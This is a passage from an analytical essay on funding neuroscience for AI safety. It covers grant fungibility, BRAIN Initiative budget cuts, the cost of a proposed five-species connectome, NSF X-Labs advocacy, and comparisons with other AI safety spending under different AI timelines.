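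The second example is a telescope array for detecting signals from other civilisations. Paul Allen and Nathan Myhrvold gave more than $30 million for it. Public support for the observatory was cut back in 2008, partly because the array had performed below expectations, and Allen had to give more. A donor who funds a question that no agency cares about may have to keep paying for it alone.

Other studies suggest that federal and private money tend to rise together. *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016) estimates that a 1% increase in federal research funding goes with a 0.41% increase in funding from non-profits. It uses a National Science Foundation survey of doctorate-granting universities and looks at changes over time within each university's fields, which removes the effect of permanent advantages such as a famous name. It also uses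 earlier funding levels to help isolate the effect of federal money.

The effect is small in dollars. The University of Oregon's *Domino effect of federal funding* gives the example of a $224,000 federal life sciences project, which would be associated with an extra $12,800 from non-profits, about 6 cents per federal dollar. Estimates that count other kinds of money are higher. *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D* found 33 cents of non-federal funding per federal dollar, and Payne found 65 cents of private donations, according to *Do funding sources complement or substitute*.

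None of these studies shows what happens to public money when a private donor gives more, so safety donations could still crowd out public funding. *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D* does suggest that other funders treat a successful federal application as a sign of quality. A safety donor who does the same will tend to pick the laboratories with the most public money, which are the ones most able to do the proposed work without the donor.

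Donors' networks also limit which laboratories they fund. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2022) analysed nearly one million grants from the tax forms of 685,397 non-profits and found that donors tend to give locally, so research quality can't be their only criterion. Foresight's 2024 grants fit this pattern, since nearly all of them went to three US states. A small donor may never hear of a laboratory abroad whose work is already closest to the question.

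### Ways to keep a grant on its purpose

The most direct protection against fungibility is to fund questions that researchers in the field don't ask, such as whether artificial social instincts would keep an AI system kind. If public money would have paid for only 5% of a project, the other 95% of the work would not have happened without safety funding.

Such projects are also the hardest for laboratories to take on, partly because of equipment. Myers notes that individual pieces routinely cost more than $100,000. Suppose a laboratory needs $300,000 of equipment and training before it can start on an unfamiliar question. A $1 million grant then leaves $700,000 for research, of which $665,000 is new. That is still more than the $400,000 from the familiar project, which would become the better buy only if set-up cost more than about $580,000. This assumes that the results are equally good,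 but newcomers to a subject may well do worse work at first.

Ideally, a project would use a laboratory's existing methods to answer a question it would not otherwise have asked. A group that already maps the hypothalamus in mice could map it in a second species with different social habits. A donor could also pay for a laboratory to change its focus, for example by covering a year of retraining. Myers wrote in 2019 that he knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus.

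NIH has used targeted calls to open up neglected fields, so an unusual question may not stay unusual. That could be good for the field. In its account of a forum on philanthropy, URA (2026), an association of research universities, says that private money can launch research that later grows through broader support. But if NIH takes over a project that a safety donor started, it will presumably judge the next stage by its value for health.

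Donors can also avoid the laboratory's priorities by hiring people outside laboratories. A theorist like Byrnes has no NIH grant that a donor's money could free up for something else. Focused research organizations take the same approach to producing tools and data.

One donor's money can still replace another's. If Astera would have paid a theorist's salary anyway, a second donor's offer only frees Astera's money for its other programmes, most of which aren't primarily about safety. Theorists outside universities may also get less criticism from experimenters, and they can't collect the data that would show them wrong. A small budget for consulting specialists, or for a joint project with a laboratory, would reduce both the lack of criticism and the lack of data.

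Donors can also pay someone to analyze public data. The BRAIN Initiative's cell atlases and connectomes cost far more than a safety donor could afford, but searching them for the circuits in Byrnes's theory may take only a salary and some computing. The analyst would look for uses that the original scientists didn't have in mind, as drug companies' researchers do for medicine. Fungibility is low because a health agency is unlikely to have paid for that search otherwise.

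The analyst can use only what others chose to record, which may be the wrong species or behaviour. Datasets are also difficult to combine. *The Most Important Unsolved Problem Nobody Is Funding*, an April 2026 blog post by an attendee of a symposium on large AI models of the brain, explains that electrodes, scalp recordings and scanners measure very different things. A model may learn the quirks of a particular hospital's equipment instead of anything about the brain, and current benchmarks are too coarse to detect this.

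The post describes a funding trap in which investors want a product, which needs a good model, which in turn needs large amounts of labelled data. Without better benchmarks, nobody can show the progress that would attract funding. A safety donor could pay for a benchmark that tests, for example, whether a model predicts how people cooperate with strangers. The benchmark would be useful to many groups, but they might use it to build better medical devices or more capable AI.

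The last option is to attach conditions to a grant. Under the university terms that Murray lists, a donor who makes a gift hands over the money at the start and has no control over how the university spends it. A grant can specify the work and the period, require progress reports, make the university return unspent money and penalise missed milestones. But grants usually carry overheads, which leave less money for the research itself. In the earlier example, a gift bought $400,000 of new work. A grant with a 68% overhead rate matches that only if its conditions raise the share of work that is new from 40% to 67%. With a 15% rate, the share has to rise only to 46%.

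Some grant conditions do little to prevent dilution. A requirement to publish the data makes the results more useful to safety researchers, but a laboratory can meet it with a dataset it was going to collect anyway. A milestone is more effective if it requires something the laboratory would otherwise have no reason to produce, such as recordings from a second species. The donor can ask to see the laboratory's existing grants and plans first, and pay in stages.

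If milestones are too strict, researchers may stick to low-risk experiments or carry on with a plan that early results have made pointless. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* recommends flexible funding and more tolerance of mid-project changes. As a compromise, a donor could fix the research question but let researchers change the method. If they want to change the question, the donor can decide again whether to fund the work.

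### The opposite worry

Some AI safety researchers fear that a large increase in public money would distort their field. Politicians can't judge the research, so they would rely on whoever appeared to be the established experts. A sudden rise in funding would attract many people whose projects sounded relevant but did little to make AI safe. These newcomers would soon be the majority, and they would train the next students and review the next grants. On this view, cancer research can tolerate a lot of poor work because clinical trials eventually show which treatments help, but nobody has an equally clear test of whether an alignment method will work on a far more capable AI system. On the most pessimistic version, no money would be better than public money.

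The claim is hard to accept as stated. Universities and public grants have supported a good deal of alignment research, and private grantmakers also rely on reputation and other superficial signs when they can't follow the technical details. The risk seems to depend more on how fast the money grows and whether anyone can check the results than on who pays. Machine learning has become a huge field, much of it publicly funded, and still makes progress, probably because researchers can test most of their claims with experiments.

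Some parts of safety-motivated neuroscience are easier to check than others. An experimenter can test whether a group of cells in the hypothalamus triggers play in rats, and an ordinary review committee can judge the proposal. It is much harder to test whether a copy of that circuit would make an AI system kinder, and few reviewers at a health agency would know how to assess that. Public money would therefore probably fund the biology but not the work of linking it to AI.

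A private donor can cause the same distortion. Astera's neuroscience pledge averages $60 million a year, more than 17 times the upper end of the strict count. If researchers come to see Astera's programme as the main source of money for work on brains and AI safety, they will have good reason to propose projects that fit its search for the brain's code. A smaller donor could counter this by funding people who think that approach is mistaken.

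## Whether public cuts make private money more valuable

The BRAIN Initiative's expired Cures Act supplement was worth $195 million in FY2026. That is almost four times the roughly $50 million that the Amaranth Foundation reports having donated or committed, and more than three times Astera's average yearly pledge for neuroscience. Donors who care about AI safety can't replace that much funding, but its loss may change what their own money achieves.

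### Substitutes and complements

If private money can substitute for public money, a cut leaves good projects unfunded, and a donor can pick the best of them. If the two are complements, private money achieves more when public money is there too. A safety project may rely on microscopes, data archives and trained people that the government pays for, and a cut that removes them makes the donor's money less useful.

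In the formula k/(S + aP), a cut to general neuroscience lowers P, which makes the next safety dollar more valuable, but it can also lower k. For neuroscience as a whole, the first effect is tiny. If S is $10 million, P is $20 billion and the usable share a is 1%, losing the supplement reduces relevant spending from $210 million to $208 million, which raises the value of the next safety dollar by less than 1%.

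The effect is larger for a question that depends heavily on the BRAIN Initiative. Suppose a tenth of the programme's budget is relevant to the question and no other public spending is. If the budget falls from $429 million to $234 million, relevant spending falls from $53 million to $33 million, and the next dollar becomes 58% more valuable. But if the loss of tools and data also makes safety projects 37% less productive, the gain disappears. Which effect is stronger depends on what the donor wants to fund.

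### Datasets, archives and people

A new dataset usually needs both public and private money. In an effort to map part of a mouse's brain, for example, Google Research contributes computing and analysis and takes no money from NIH. NIH supports the rest of the work, including the tissue preparation and imaging that Google's analysis depends on. A donor who starts a similar project from scratch after a cut in public funding has to pay for more of the preparation, so the two kinds of money are complements.

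The exception is a team that loses its grant partway through a project. In 2025, researchers working on a mouse connectome at several institutions lost federal grants because of the government's cuts to Harvard, according to The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*. The sums can be modest. NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS*, the record of a grant to a Harvard centre for mouse connectomics, lists an award of $3.3 million for FY2024 and a project due to run until August 2028. If a team like this still has its microscopes, tissue and staff, a donor can fund the remaining work without paying the start-up costs again. The cut then makes private money more valuable, but only until the staff find other jobs.

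NIH has already paid for the experiments that produced existing data, but analysts still depend on public money to keep the data available. The BRAIN Initiative has funded eight archives, which hold thousands of datasets and nearly 14 petabytes (14 million gigabytes) of data, according to *BRAIN Initiative*, the National Institute of Mental Health's case for continuing to support the archives. If an archive closed, an analyst looking for the circuits in Byrnes's theory could lose the data she needed.

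The archives cost little compared with the data they store. HigherGov's *BRAIN Initiative* (2024) lists a call in which NIH planned to spend $4 million on three or four archive awards, or $1 million to $1.3 million each, and expected costs to rise after the first year. At that price, all eight archives would cost $8 million to $11 million a year, less than 5% of the $234 million projected for BRAIN in FY2027. NIMH (2026) has forecast another call with ten expected awards but gave no budget. Cuts do little immediate harm to this kind of project as long as the archives stay open, but over several years the cuts lower its value because fewer new datasets arrive.

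Scientists who have lost grants are the clearest case of substitution. The Transmitter's *Amid funding uncertainty, neuroscientists report a mix of cynicism, persistence* (2026) describes cancelled and delayed grants and quotes the neuroscientist Nicole Rust, who thinks researchers should "revisit the value equation" because uncertainty may last. Myers found that scientists put a high price on changing direction, and this could lower it. Guaranteed money has also become more attractive as NIH's success rate has fallen. In FY2024, a guaranteed $1 million had the same expected value as an NIH application for $5.3 million. A year later, it had the same expected value as an application for $7.7 million.

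A donor can therefore hire better people for the same money, and the donation is unlikely to replace public funding because these scientists have no public grant for the same work. But a scientist whose laboratory has closed may no longer have animals or microscopes, so she is more useful for theory or data analysis than for experiments. If cuts continue for many years, fewer people will train as neuroscientists, and this hiring advantage will shrink.

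### When filling a gap helps AI safety

Replacing a cancelled grant may be a poor use of a safety donor's money, even if the loss to science is serious. In *The BRAIN Initiative*, Miller, Chen and colleagues warned that a 40% cut threatened work on basic questions about the brain and new treatments for its disorders. These are good reasons for public funding, but they aren't about AI. Doris Tsao, now at Astera, was one of the article's nine authors.

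Whether a rescue is worthwhile depends on the fraction of the project that bears on the safety question and the chance that nobody else would pay for it. If half of a cancelled project is relevant and there is a 50% chance that another funder would save it, a rescue buys an average of 25 cents of extra safety work per dollar. The gift to a mouse laboratory in the earlier fungibility example bought 40 cents. If only 1% of the project is relevant, the rescue buys at most a cent per dollar.

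After the government terminated Harvard's grants, the university planned to commit $250 million of its own money to the affected research, The Transmitter reported. That is more than BRAIN's projected budget for FY2027. A donor who had immediately offered to fund one of the affected projects might only have replaced money that Harvard would otherwise have spent on it.

Replacing lost public funding makes the most sense when other safety projects can't proceed without what it paid for. An archive that costs $1 million a year may be worth saving even if only a few of its users work on AI safety, provided those few can't get the data elsewhere.

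### What different sums buy

The projects that safety donors might support differ in cost by a factor of several hundred.

| Sum | What it could buy | Basis for the price |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | One theorist for a year | Assumed salary and other costs |
| About $1 million a year | A team of three to six investigators, or one data archive | NIH calls for applications |
| $3.3 million a year | A centre for mouse connectomics | NIH award to Harvard, FY2024 |
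| $30 million | One mouse connectome | Projection by Marblestone and Payne |
| $150 million over five years | Five connectomes and a facility to make more | Proposal by Marblestone and Payne |

A typical Foresight grant would pay for two to six months of the theorist's time. The $150 million would pay for 750 years of it, or for 150 years of work by teams costing $1 million a year each. The connectome project is harder to scale down, since mapping one mouse brain wouldn't allow the comparison between species that Marblestone wants.

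### The plan to map five brains

Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne published their plan through the Institute for Progress in August 2025. They call it the Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative and chose animals whose social behaviour differs sharply:

- They include male and female laboratory mice, presumably as a baseline, since neuroscientists know mice best.
- The prairie vole forms lasting pairs, an extreme form of social bonding.
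- The tree shrew is more closely related to primates and defends its territory fiercely.
- The naked mole-rat lives in highly cooperative colonies, so its brain may contain a different solution to the problem of rewarding cooperation.

The paper refers to five species, but its list contains four, with both a male and a female mouse. The work is affordable because the brains are small. Mineault and colleagues estimated that mapping a macaque brain with electron microscopes would cost $1.5 trillion to $4.3 trillion, based on scaling up the cost for a mouse.

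Staff would cut each brain into hundreds of thick slabs, label the neurons with molecular barcodes and photograph the slabs in three dimensions. Software would then trace the neurons and find their synapses, the connections between them. An electron microscope would provide more detailed images to check the results against. About $50 million would pay for microscopes, robots and data storage, and $100 million for running costs such as staff, supplies and cloud computing.

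| Year | Main milestones |
|---|---|
| 1 | Install microscopes, test sample preparation and release images of 10 cubic millimetres of brain |
| 2 | Deliver the male mouse connectome, with cell types and major neurotransmitters |
| 3 | Label the reward circuits and launch an online viewer that AI laboratories can query |
| 4 | Add three more species and invite alignment researchers to search the maps for steering circuits |
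| 5 | Finish the datasets, open the facility to outside users at cost and plan further uses with other agencies |

The milestones include no delivery date for the female mouse. Alignment researchers also join late, as the organised search for steering circuits begins only in the fourth year. If AI developers make their most important design choices before then, the maps will come too late to affect those choices.

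Marblestone and Payne want a focused research organization to do the work and pass its equipment to other projects when it closes. They doubt that a company would pay for the maps, because anyone could use them and no drug or biotechnology firm could capture most of the benefit. They argue that university laboratories can't keep dozens of engineers on one goal for five years, because academics need publications for tenure and have to keep renewing their grants.

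The argument about companies is plausible for the project as a whole. Google's contribution in computing and analysis shows that a company may help with part of it, but NIH still funds the rest. The argument about universities is weaker. NIH's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity Across Scales* describes an existing programme to develop the capacity to map whole brains, and the Harvard centre's grant was for five years. But the cancelled Harvard grants show that one university's dispute with the government can stop work at several others. A separate organization would avoid that risk, though one funded by Congress could still lose its budget.

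Both authors already lead work of this kind. Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, and Payne heads E11 Bio, whose technology the new organization would use. Their experience makes them well qualified to plan the project, but they also have a stake in it, so outside estimates of the cost matter.

### How firm the $30 million is

The $30 million for one mouse brain is the whole $150 million budget, including equipment, divided by five. Marblestone and Payne present it as a near-term price. Older estimates are hundreds of times higher, mostly because of proofreading, which means manually correcting the software's errors.

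Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* estimates that proofreading one mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years with current technology. According to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, Wellcome estimated in 2023 that this would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, compared with $200 million to $300 million for imaging. The $7 billion figure works out to $70,000 per person-year.

The cost per neuron gives a second check. It fell from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, according to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows it heading towards $1 by 2030. Schons gives a mouse about 70 million neurons, which leads to these totals:

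| Basis | Cost per neuron | One mouse brain |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome's 2023 estimate, imaging and proofreading | $103–304 | $7.2–21.3 billion |
| Recent zebrafish larvae | $100 | $7 billion |
| Trend for 2030 | $1 | $70 million |
| Marblestone and Payne | $0.43 | $30 million |

The proposal therefore assumes a price less than half what the trend suggests for 2030, even though its first mouse brain would be due two years after the project starts. The totals per neuron are also rough guides, because mouse neurons are much larger than those of zebrafish larvae and make more connections.

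E11 Bio hopes to cut costs mainly by letting software use the barcodes to correct its own errors. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, predicted that costs would fall at least 100-fold within five years. A 100-fold cut would lower Wellcome's estimate to between $72 million and $213 million for one brain. Payne expected later brains to cost tens of millions of dollars, perhaps as little as $10 million, but only after someone had paid for development and equipment. He also warned that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost over $1 billion, so the software will have to compress them as they arrive.

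Imaging could also be a bottleneck. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) calculates that, with one method, 400 microscopes costing $100 million in total would take 3.75 years to image a mouse brain. Marblestone and Payne have half as much money for all their equipment and want the first brain within two years. They would need a method almost four times as fast per dollar, and faster still if installation takes up most of the first year. Payne claims that light microscopes can match the speed and resolution of electron microscopes at a tenth of the cost, which would be enough if it holds at this scale. Todd Huffman, who co-wrote the imaging study, is on E11 Bio's team, so the study isn't fully independent.

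Progress since the proposal has been slower than its schedule requires. Marblestone and Payne wrote in August 2025 that the technology was ready for a new organization to apply to five brains. Two months later, E11 Bio (2025) acknowledged in releasing its barcoding method that nobody had traced neurons through a block of sliced tissue even one millimetre on each side. A whole mouse brain would make about 500 such blocks. E11 Bio also cited a recent study in which tracing about 1,500 mouse neurons took more than a million manual corrections, or over 600 per neuron.

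E11 Bio's *Scalable brain circuit mapping for transformative neuroscience* shows a sparse set of neurons traced through 10 million cubic microns (0.01 cubic millimetres) of a mouse's hippocampus, or a fifty-thousandth of the brain. The proposal's first-year pilot would be 1,000 times larger. Payne plans to increase the volume tenfold each year. At that rate, a team starting from 0.01 cubic millimetres in October 2025 would reach a whole mouse brain in mid-2030. As of May 2026, the newest entry on E11 Bio's blog was from October 2025.

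A safety donor would do better to pay for the ten-cubic-millimetre pilot first than to commit $30 million or $150 million now. The pilot would show whether the barcodes remove most of the proofreading. The price depends on the assumption that they do.

Even a cheap connectome might do little for AI safety. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that investing $100 million in brain emulation before AGI is probably not cost-effective. Most of the benefit it finds comes from an unlikely scenario with a worldwide moratorium on AI. But the post is about running copies of human brains on computers, whereas Marblestone and Payne want to find reward circuits that engineers could imitate. Finding those circuits requires much less than a working copy of a brain, though the benefit still depends on AI developers being able to use what the maps reveal.

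### Asking Congress for the money

A donor could pay people to persuade Congress to fund the maps instead of funding them directly. Marblestone and Payne ask for an extra $30 million a year for NSF for five years, about 0.3% of its FY2026 budget. They point out that NSF took part in the BRAIN Initiative from its launch in 2013, but the Cures Act supported only NIH's share.

Suppose a donor can give $1 million directly to a connectome project or spend it on advocacy for the full $150 million in federal funding. If a federal dollar is worth as much as the donor's, advocacy does better when it raises the chance of getting that funding by more than 0.67 percentage points (1 in 150). The required increase is larger if Congress funds only one year, or if the donor's best direct grant does more for safety than the connectomes would.

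| Money secured | Federal dollar worth as much as a direct grant | Federal dollar worth a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|
| $150 million | 0.67 points | 6.7 points |
| $30 million, first year only | 3.3 points | 33 points |

Only the change caused by the campaign counts. If there was already a 5% chance that Congress would fund the project and the campaign raised it to 5.5%, the 0.5-point increase would fall short of even the lowest threshold. The table also assumes that the money is new. If NSF paid for the connectomes by cutting cognitive science, AI safety could lose some useful research. That is a real possibility while the House committee is proposing deep cuts to science agencies.

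Advocacy for the whole BRAIN Initiative is a worse investment for an AI safety donor. If 1% of the initiative's funding supports work relevant to safety, restoring the $195 million for a year would fund $1.95 million of that work. A $1 million campaign would have to raise the chance of restoring the money by 51 percentage points to match a direct grant of the same size.

No agency appears to have adopted the five-brain project, but NSF has taken up the idea of funding independent research organizations. In August 2025, Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress proposed funding 25 such organizations, called X-Labs, at $10 million to $50 million a year each, according to the American Institute of Physics. Marblestone and Payne designed their project to fit that proposal. NSF asked for comments on a similar programme in December, and in May 2026 it announced $1.5 billion over ten years for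 what it also calls X-Labs.

NSF credits think tanks, among others, with informing the design, and the decision came nine months after Watney's proposal, which is encouraging for advocates. But Watney said the idea had been around for a while, so advocates can't credit his campaign with the whole $1.5 billion.

The awards' size would suit a connectome project. NSF plans to give each team up to $1.5 million for an initial planning phase and up to $50 million a year for those it selects to continue. The 2026 topics fit less well. The first two were quantum systems and scientific instruments, and in September NSF completed the list with AI for physical systems, the link between biological sequences and their functions, and the physical limits of computation.

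Scientific instruments come closest to fitting the five-brain project. NSF's *Scientific Instrumentation for Sensing and Imaging* includes among its examples sensors that follow the activity of a whole brain, cell by cell, over long periods. These would record neurons' activity rather than the connections a connectome maps. NSF also wants X-Labs to go beyond publications and datasets and develop technology that private investors can take over, while the project's main product would be a free dataset. A team could still apply with a new microscope or tracing method and use the connectome to demonstrate it.

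Applications for the instruments topic closed in July 2026. NSF planned to start the first teams in November (December, according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*) and the larger awards in August 2027. As of early December, NSF had not listed any winners on its programme page. In September, it had asked for suggestions for further topics. Helping neuroscientists make the case for connectomics to NSF would cost far less than a $1 million campaign in Congress.

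## How neuroscience compares with other uses of AI safety money

A donor who can fund a theorist, a data archive or a pilot connectome could instead fund AI safety research unrelated to neuroscience. The opportunity cost of a grant is the value of the best alternative use of the money. That alternative differs between donors, so one donor may be right to fund a project and another right to decline it, even if they agree on everything about the project itself.

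### Two donors and one project

Suppose a $1 million study of social behaviour in mice would bring $2 million of benefits for AI safety and $3 million for medicine. An AI safety fund should turn it down if the fund could instead spend the money on tests of existing AI systems that would bring $8 million of benefits. For a brain research foundation whose best alternative is a dementia study that would bring $4 million of benefits, the mouse study is the better choice by $1 million. The foundation would do better to test AI systems, but its donor or charter may not allow that.

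The Foresight Institute resembles the AI safety fund, because its neuroscience applicants compete in the same call with projects on local computing and coordination. The Amaranth Foundation is closer to the second case, since its grants for work on brains and AI probably displace research on ageing.

It is harder to tell whether Jed McCaleb's funding of brain research at Astera took money from other AI safety work. His other foundation, the Navigation Fund, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide to the field's donors, the plan seems not to have materialised and is no longer on the fund's website. If Astera's brain research replaced that funding, other AI safety work lost up to $20 million a year. It lost nothing if McCaleb would otherwise have funded different science. Neither foundation appears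 to have said which is true.

### How much AI safety research receives

Philanthropy is the best-documented source of AI safety money. Manifund's figures for 13 funders add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Both totals include some double counting, and they cover governance and training programmes as well as research.

More than half of the money comes from Coefficient Giving. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports funding for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

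AI companies don't publish comparable budgets. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) compares their investment in safety staff to "a rounding error" beside what they spend on making AI more powerful. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) uses the companies' publications as a proxy, which leaves out unpublished work and doesn't measure what any of the research cost.

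*Safety Spending at Scale*, an unaudited online estimate for 2025, gives the only breakdown across all sectors. It is a weak source. For example, it puts philanthropy at $150–250 million, well below what Coefficient Giving alone committed. The table replaces that figure with the total from Manifund's list and keeps its other figures as rough guesses.

| Source of AI safety money, 2025 | $ million |
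|---|---|
| Philanthropy | 566 |
| AI companies' own research | 400–700 |
| Governments | 100–200 |
| Universities | 50–100 |
| Total | 1,116–1,566 |

The companies' figure includes training with human feedback, which also makes products easier to sell, so a stricter definition of safety research would lower the figure. Universities may receive some of the philanthropic and government money, in which case the total includes it twice.

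Neuroscience gets very little AI safety money. The strict count of $0.2–3.4 million a year is 0.01% to 0.3% of the total. The middle count of $66–93 million would be 4% to 8%, but most of it is Astera's pledge, which the total doesn't include.

Neuroscience is also missing from the funders' stated priorities. None of Manifund's 13 profiles mentions it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a $2–4 million round for human self-enhancement and empowerment that might support some related work, but it had not published any recommendations by 1 November 2026. The AI companies and several philanthropists have a joint fund worth just over $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that share more than $5 million, none of them in neuroscience.

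*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for all AI safety funding in 2017, close to the illustrative $10 million a year for safety-motivated neuroscience now.

### How good neuroscience has to be

If a marginal dollar is worth k/R, where R is a field's current funding, a field with $10 million has a 130-fold advantage over one with $1.3 billion only if k is the same for both. k can't be the same, because all other AI safety research together could surely contribute more than neuroscience.

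A more useful comparison is to find how small neuroscience's k could be before the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. That threshold depends on the usable share, which is the fraction of the $20 billion spent on general neuroscience that is relevant and therefore counts toward R.

| Usable share of general neuroscience | R for neuroscience | Advantage in neglectedness | Break-even k, compared with other AI safety research |
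|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | 130-fold | 0.8% |
| 0.05% | $20 million | 65-fold | 1.5% |
| 1% | $210 million | 6-fold | 16% |

A donor who thinks neuroscience has 3% of the potential of other AI safety research should therefore fund it in the first two cases but not in the third. With logarithmic returns, money does the most good when each field's R is proportional to its k, which suggests that neuroscience should have 3% of $1.3 billion, or $39 million. At a usable share of 0.05%, general neuroscience already supplies $10 million of that, leaving $29 million for safety donors to provide. At 1%, it supplies $200 million, which is already more than the $39 million needed.

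These break-even percentages are falling because funding for other AI safety research is growing, so a donor gives up less by funding something else. Philanthropy alone is on course to add about $1.3 billion in 2026. If that doubles the total for other AI safety research and nothing else changes, the percentages halve. More money may follow. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate of $37–100 billion a year in potential new giving to all causes, and models how much of it could reach AI safety.

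Neuroscience isn't the only small field, and donors looking for neglected questions can find some that need no lab work. The Corrigibility Research Fund, for example, supports research on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. Manifund reports that the fund gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

### The discount for late arrival

A result can only influence AI systems that developers haven't finished designing, so its expected value is its value if it comes in time, multiplied by the chance that it does.

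*Cause Area* estimated in 2022, based on the history of earlier devices, that useful neurotechnology needs 10 to 20 years of concerted effort. Electrode arrays for the cortex, for example, took about 15 years from conception to the first animal studies and another 10 to reach people. An electrode that surgeons place through a blood vessel took about six years for each step.

Widespread use takes longer, about 30 years on average from the first demonstration in people. But the essay argues that AI safety wouldn't have to wait, because a better brain scanner could help even if only a few people used it. In its example, a system learns its values by imitating one person, and a scanner could give developers better access to that person's moral judgements. The essay's leading candidate for such a scanner is ultrasound imaging.

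Counting from 2022, the estimate gives 2032–2042. But the essay also found almost no funding for this purpose, so the concerted effort may not have started. Counting from the end of 2026 gives 2036–2046. The estimate covers devices for people, and a theorist or a team working with existing data could finish much sooner.

Whether those dates are too late depends on the forecast. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder is mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's is mid-2030. An automated coder is AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

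The slower forecast comes from a survey of AI experts, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

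Part of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from these definitions, since an automated coder could exist years before such a system. The experts may also be too cautious. In the same survey, they expected the best AI to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of 2026. A model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed.

The table applies both forecasts to three projects that start in January 2027. Each project would be worth $10 million to AI safety if its results came in time.

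| Time to result | Ready in | Chance of being in time, fast forecast | Expected value | Chance of being in time, slow forecast | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | January 2030 | 40% | $4.0 million | 95% | $9.5 million |
| 10 years | January 2037 | 15% | $1.5 million | 83% | $8.3 million |
| 20 years | January 2047 | 4% | $0.4 million | 65% | $6.5 million |

The fast columns use the arrival of the automated coder as the deadline. In August the AI Futures Project published odds from a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, who gives a 60% chance of one by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, assuming that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. The chance that there is still no automated coder therefore halves between those dates, from 40% to 20%, and the table assumes that it keeps halving every five years. The slow columns multiply the experts' dates by their 80%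 and spread the probability evenly between those dates.

To be equally worth funding, a 20-year project has to be ten times as valuable as a three-year one on the fast forecast, but only about one and a half times as valuable on the slow forecast. If a donor gives both forecasts equal weight, the 20-year project has a 35% chance of being in time. Of those 35 percentage points, 33 come from the slow forecast, so the case for funding the project depends mostly on the possibility that AGI is decades away.

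A tenfold discount wouldn't cancel a 130-fold or 65-fold advantage in neglectedness, but it would more than cancel a sixfold one. The deadline is also less strict than it appears in the table, because developers will probably keep redesigning their systems after the first automated coder, and a brain-mapping project can release useful data before it ends.

AI could also speed up neuroscience. In *Building AI Neuroscience*, Mineault (2026) writes that a single project can occupy postdocs and graduate students for a decade, and considers AI agents that read the literature, propose hypotheses and write the analysis code. But breeding animals and imaging tissue would still take time, and similar agents would probably speed up AI research too, leaving less time for neuroscience to contribute to safety. If the agents become good enough, data collection will be the slow part of neuroscience, which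 is a reason to start collecting data early and leave some of the analysis for later.

In a request for information, the Amaranth Foundation also asked what neuroscience could offer if AGI came within about three years. Of the roadmap's eight proposals, the behavioural models, the evolutionary training stages and interpretability fit that timeline best because they need little new data from brains. Even on Marblestone and Payne's own schedule, their five brain maps would take five years.

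Because AI timelines are uncertain, Coefficient Giving has one team planning for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different timelines. Most projects that need new brain data would make sense only as part of that hedge.

### Studying AI systems directly

Researchers can already experiment on the AI systems they worry about. They can read the activity of every artificial neuron, copy the system, change one part and rerun the test. By contrast, recording from a mouse's visual cortex requires surgery, takes hours and captures only a small fraction of its neurons.

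Marblestone and Payne expect to spend $30 million on one mouse connectome. In a 2026 funding round, grantmaking.ai, a project housed under Manifund, gave 33 AI safety projects an average of about $30,000 each. The connectome money would pay for almost 1,000 grants of that size. Not all of them would be good, but a donor would learn within a year or two which were worth continuing.

Direct study covers only existing systems. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that the brain's algorithms can definitely reach AGI, whereas today's AI algorithms are not AGI. If developers need something closer to the brain, experiments on current models may reveal little about that system's motives. Sceptics can answer that larger versions of current designs have repeatedly done better than critics expected, while neuroscience has contributed less and less to AI progress. These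 points make brain-like AGI less likely but don't rule it out.

Neuroscience could also provide data about people that no experiment on an AI system can. *Cause Area* suggests detecting moral intuitions and uncertainty from brain activity, without asking people for a conscious answer. Developers could use these measurements as training data, or put the same moral question to a person and an AI system and compare how each reached its answer. But asking people is far cheaper, so brain recordings would be worth the extra money only if they revealed something that people can't or won't report.

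Some projects combine the two approaches. Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* supports simulated modules based on brain functions such as empathy, and the use of neuroscientists' tools to study brains and AI systems side by side. Testing one of these modules on existing AI models costs about as much as any other small AI safety project, so the objection about cost applies mainly to new brain recordings and maps.

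### Research that makes AI more capable

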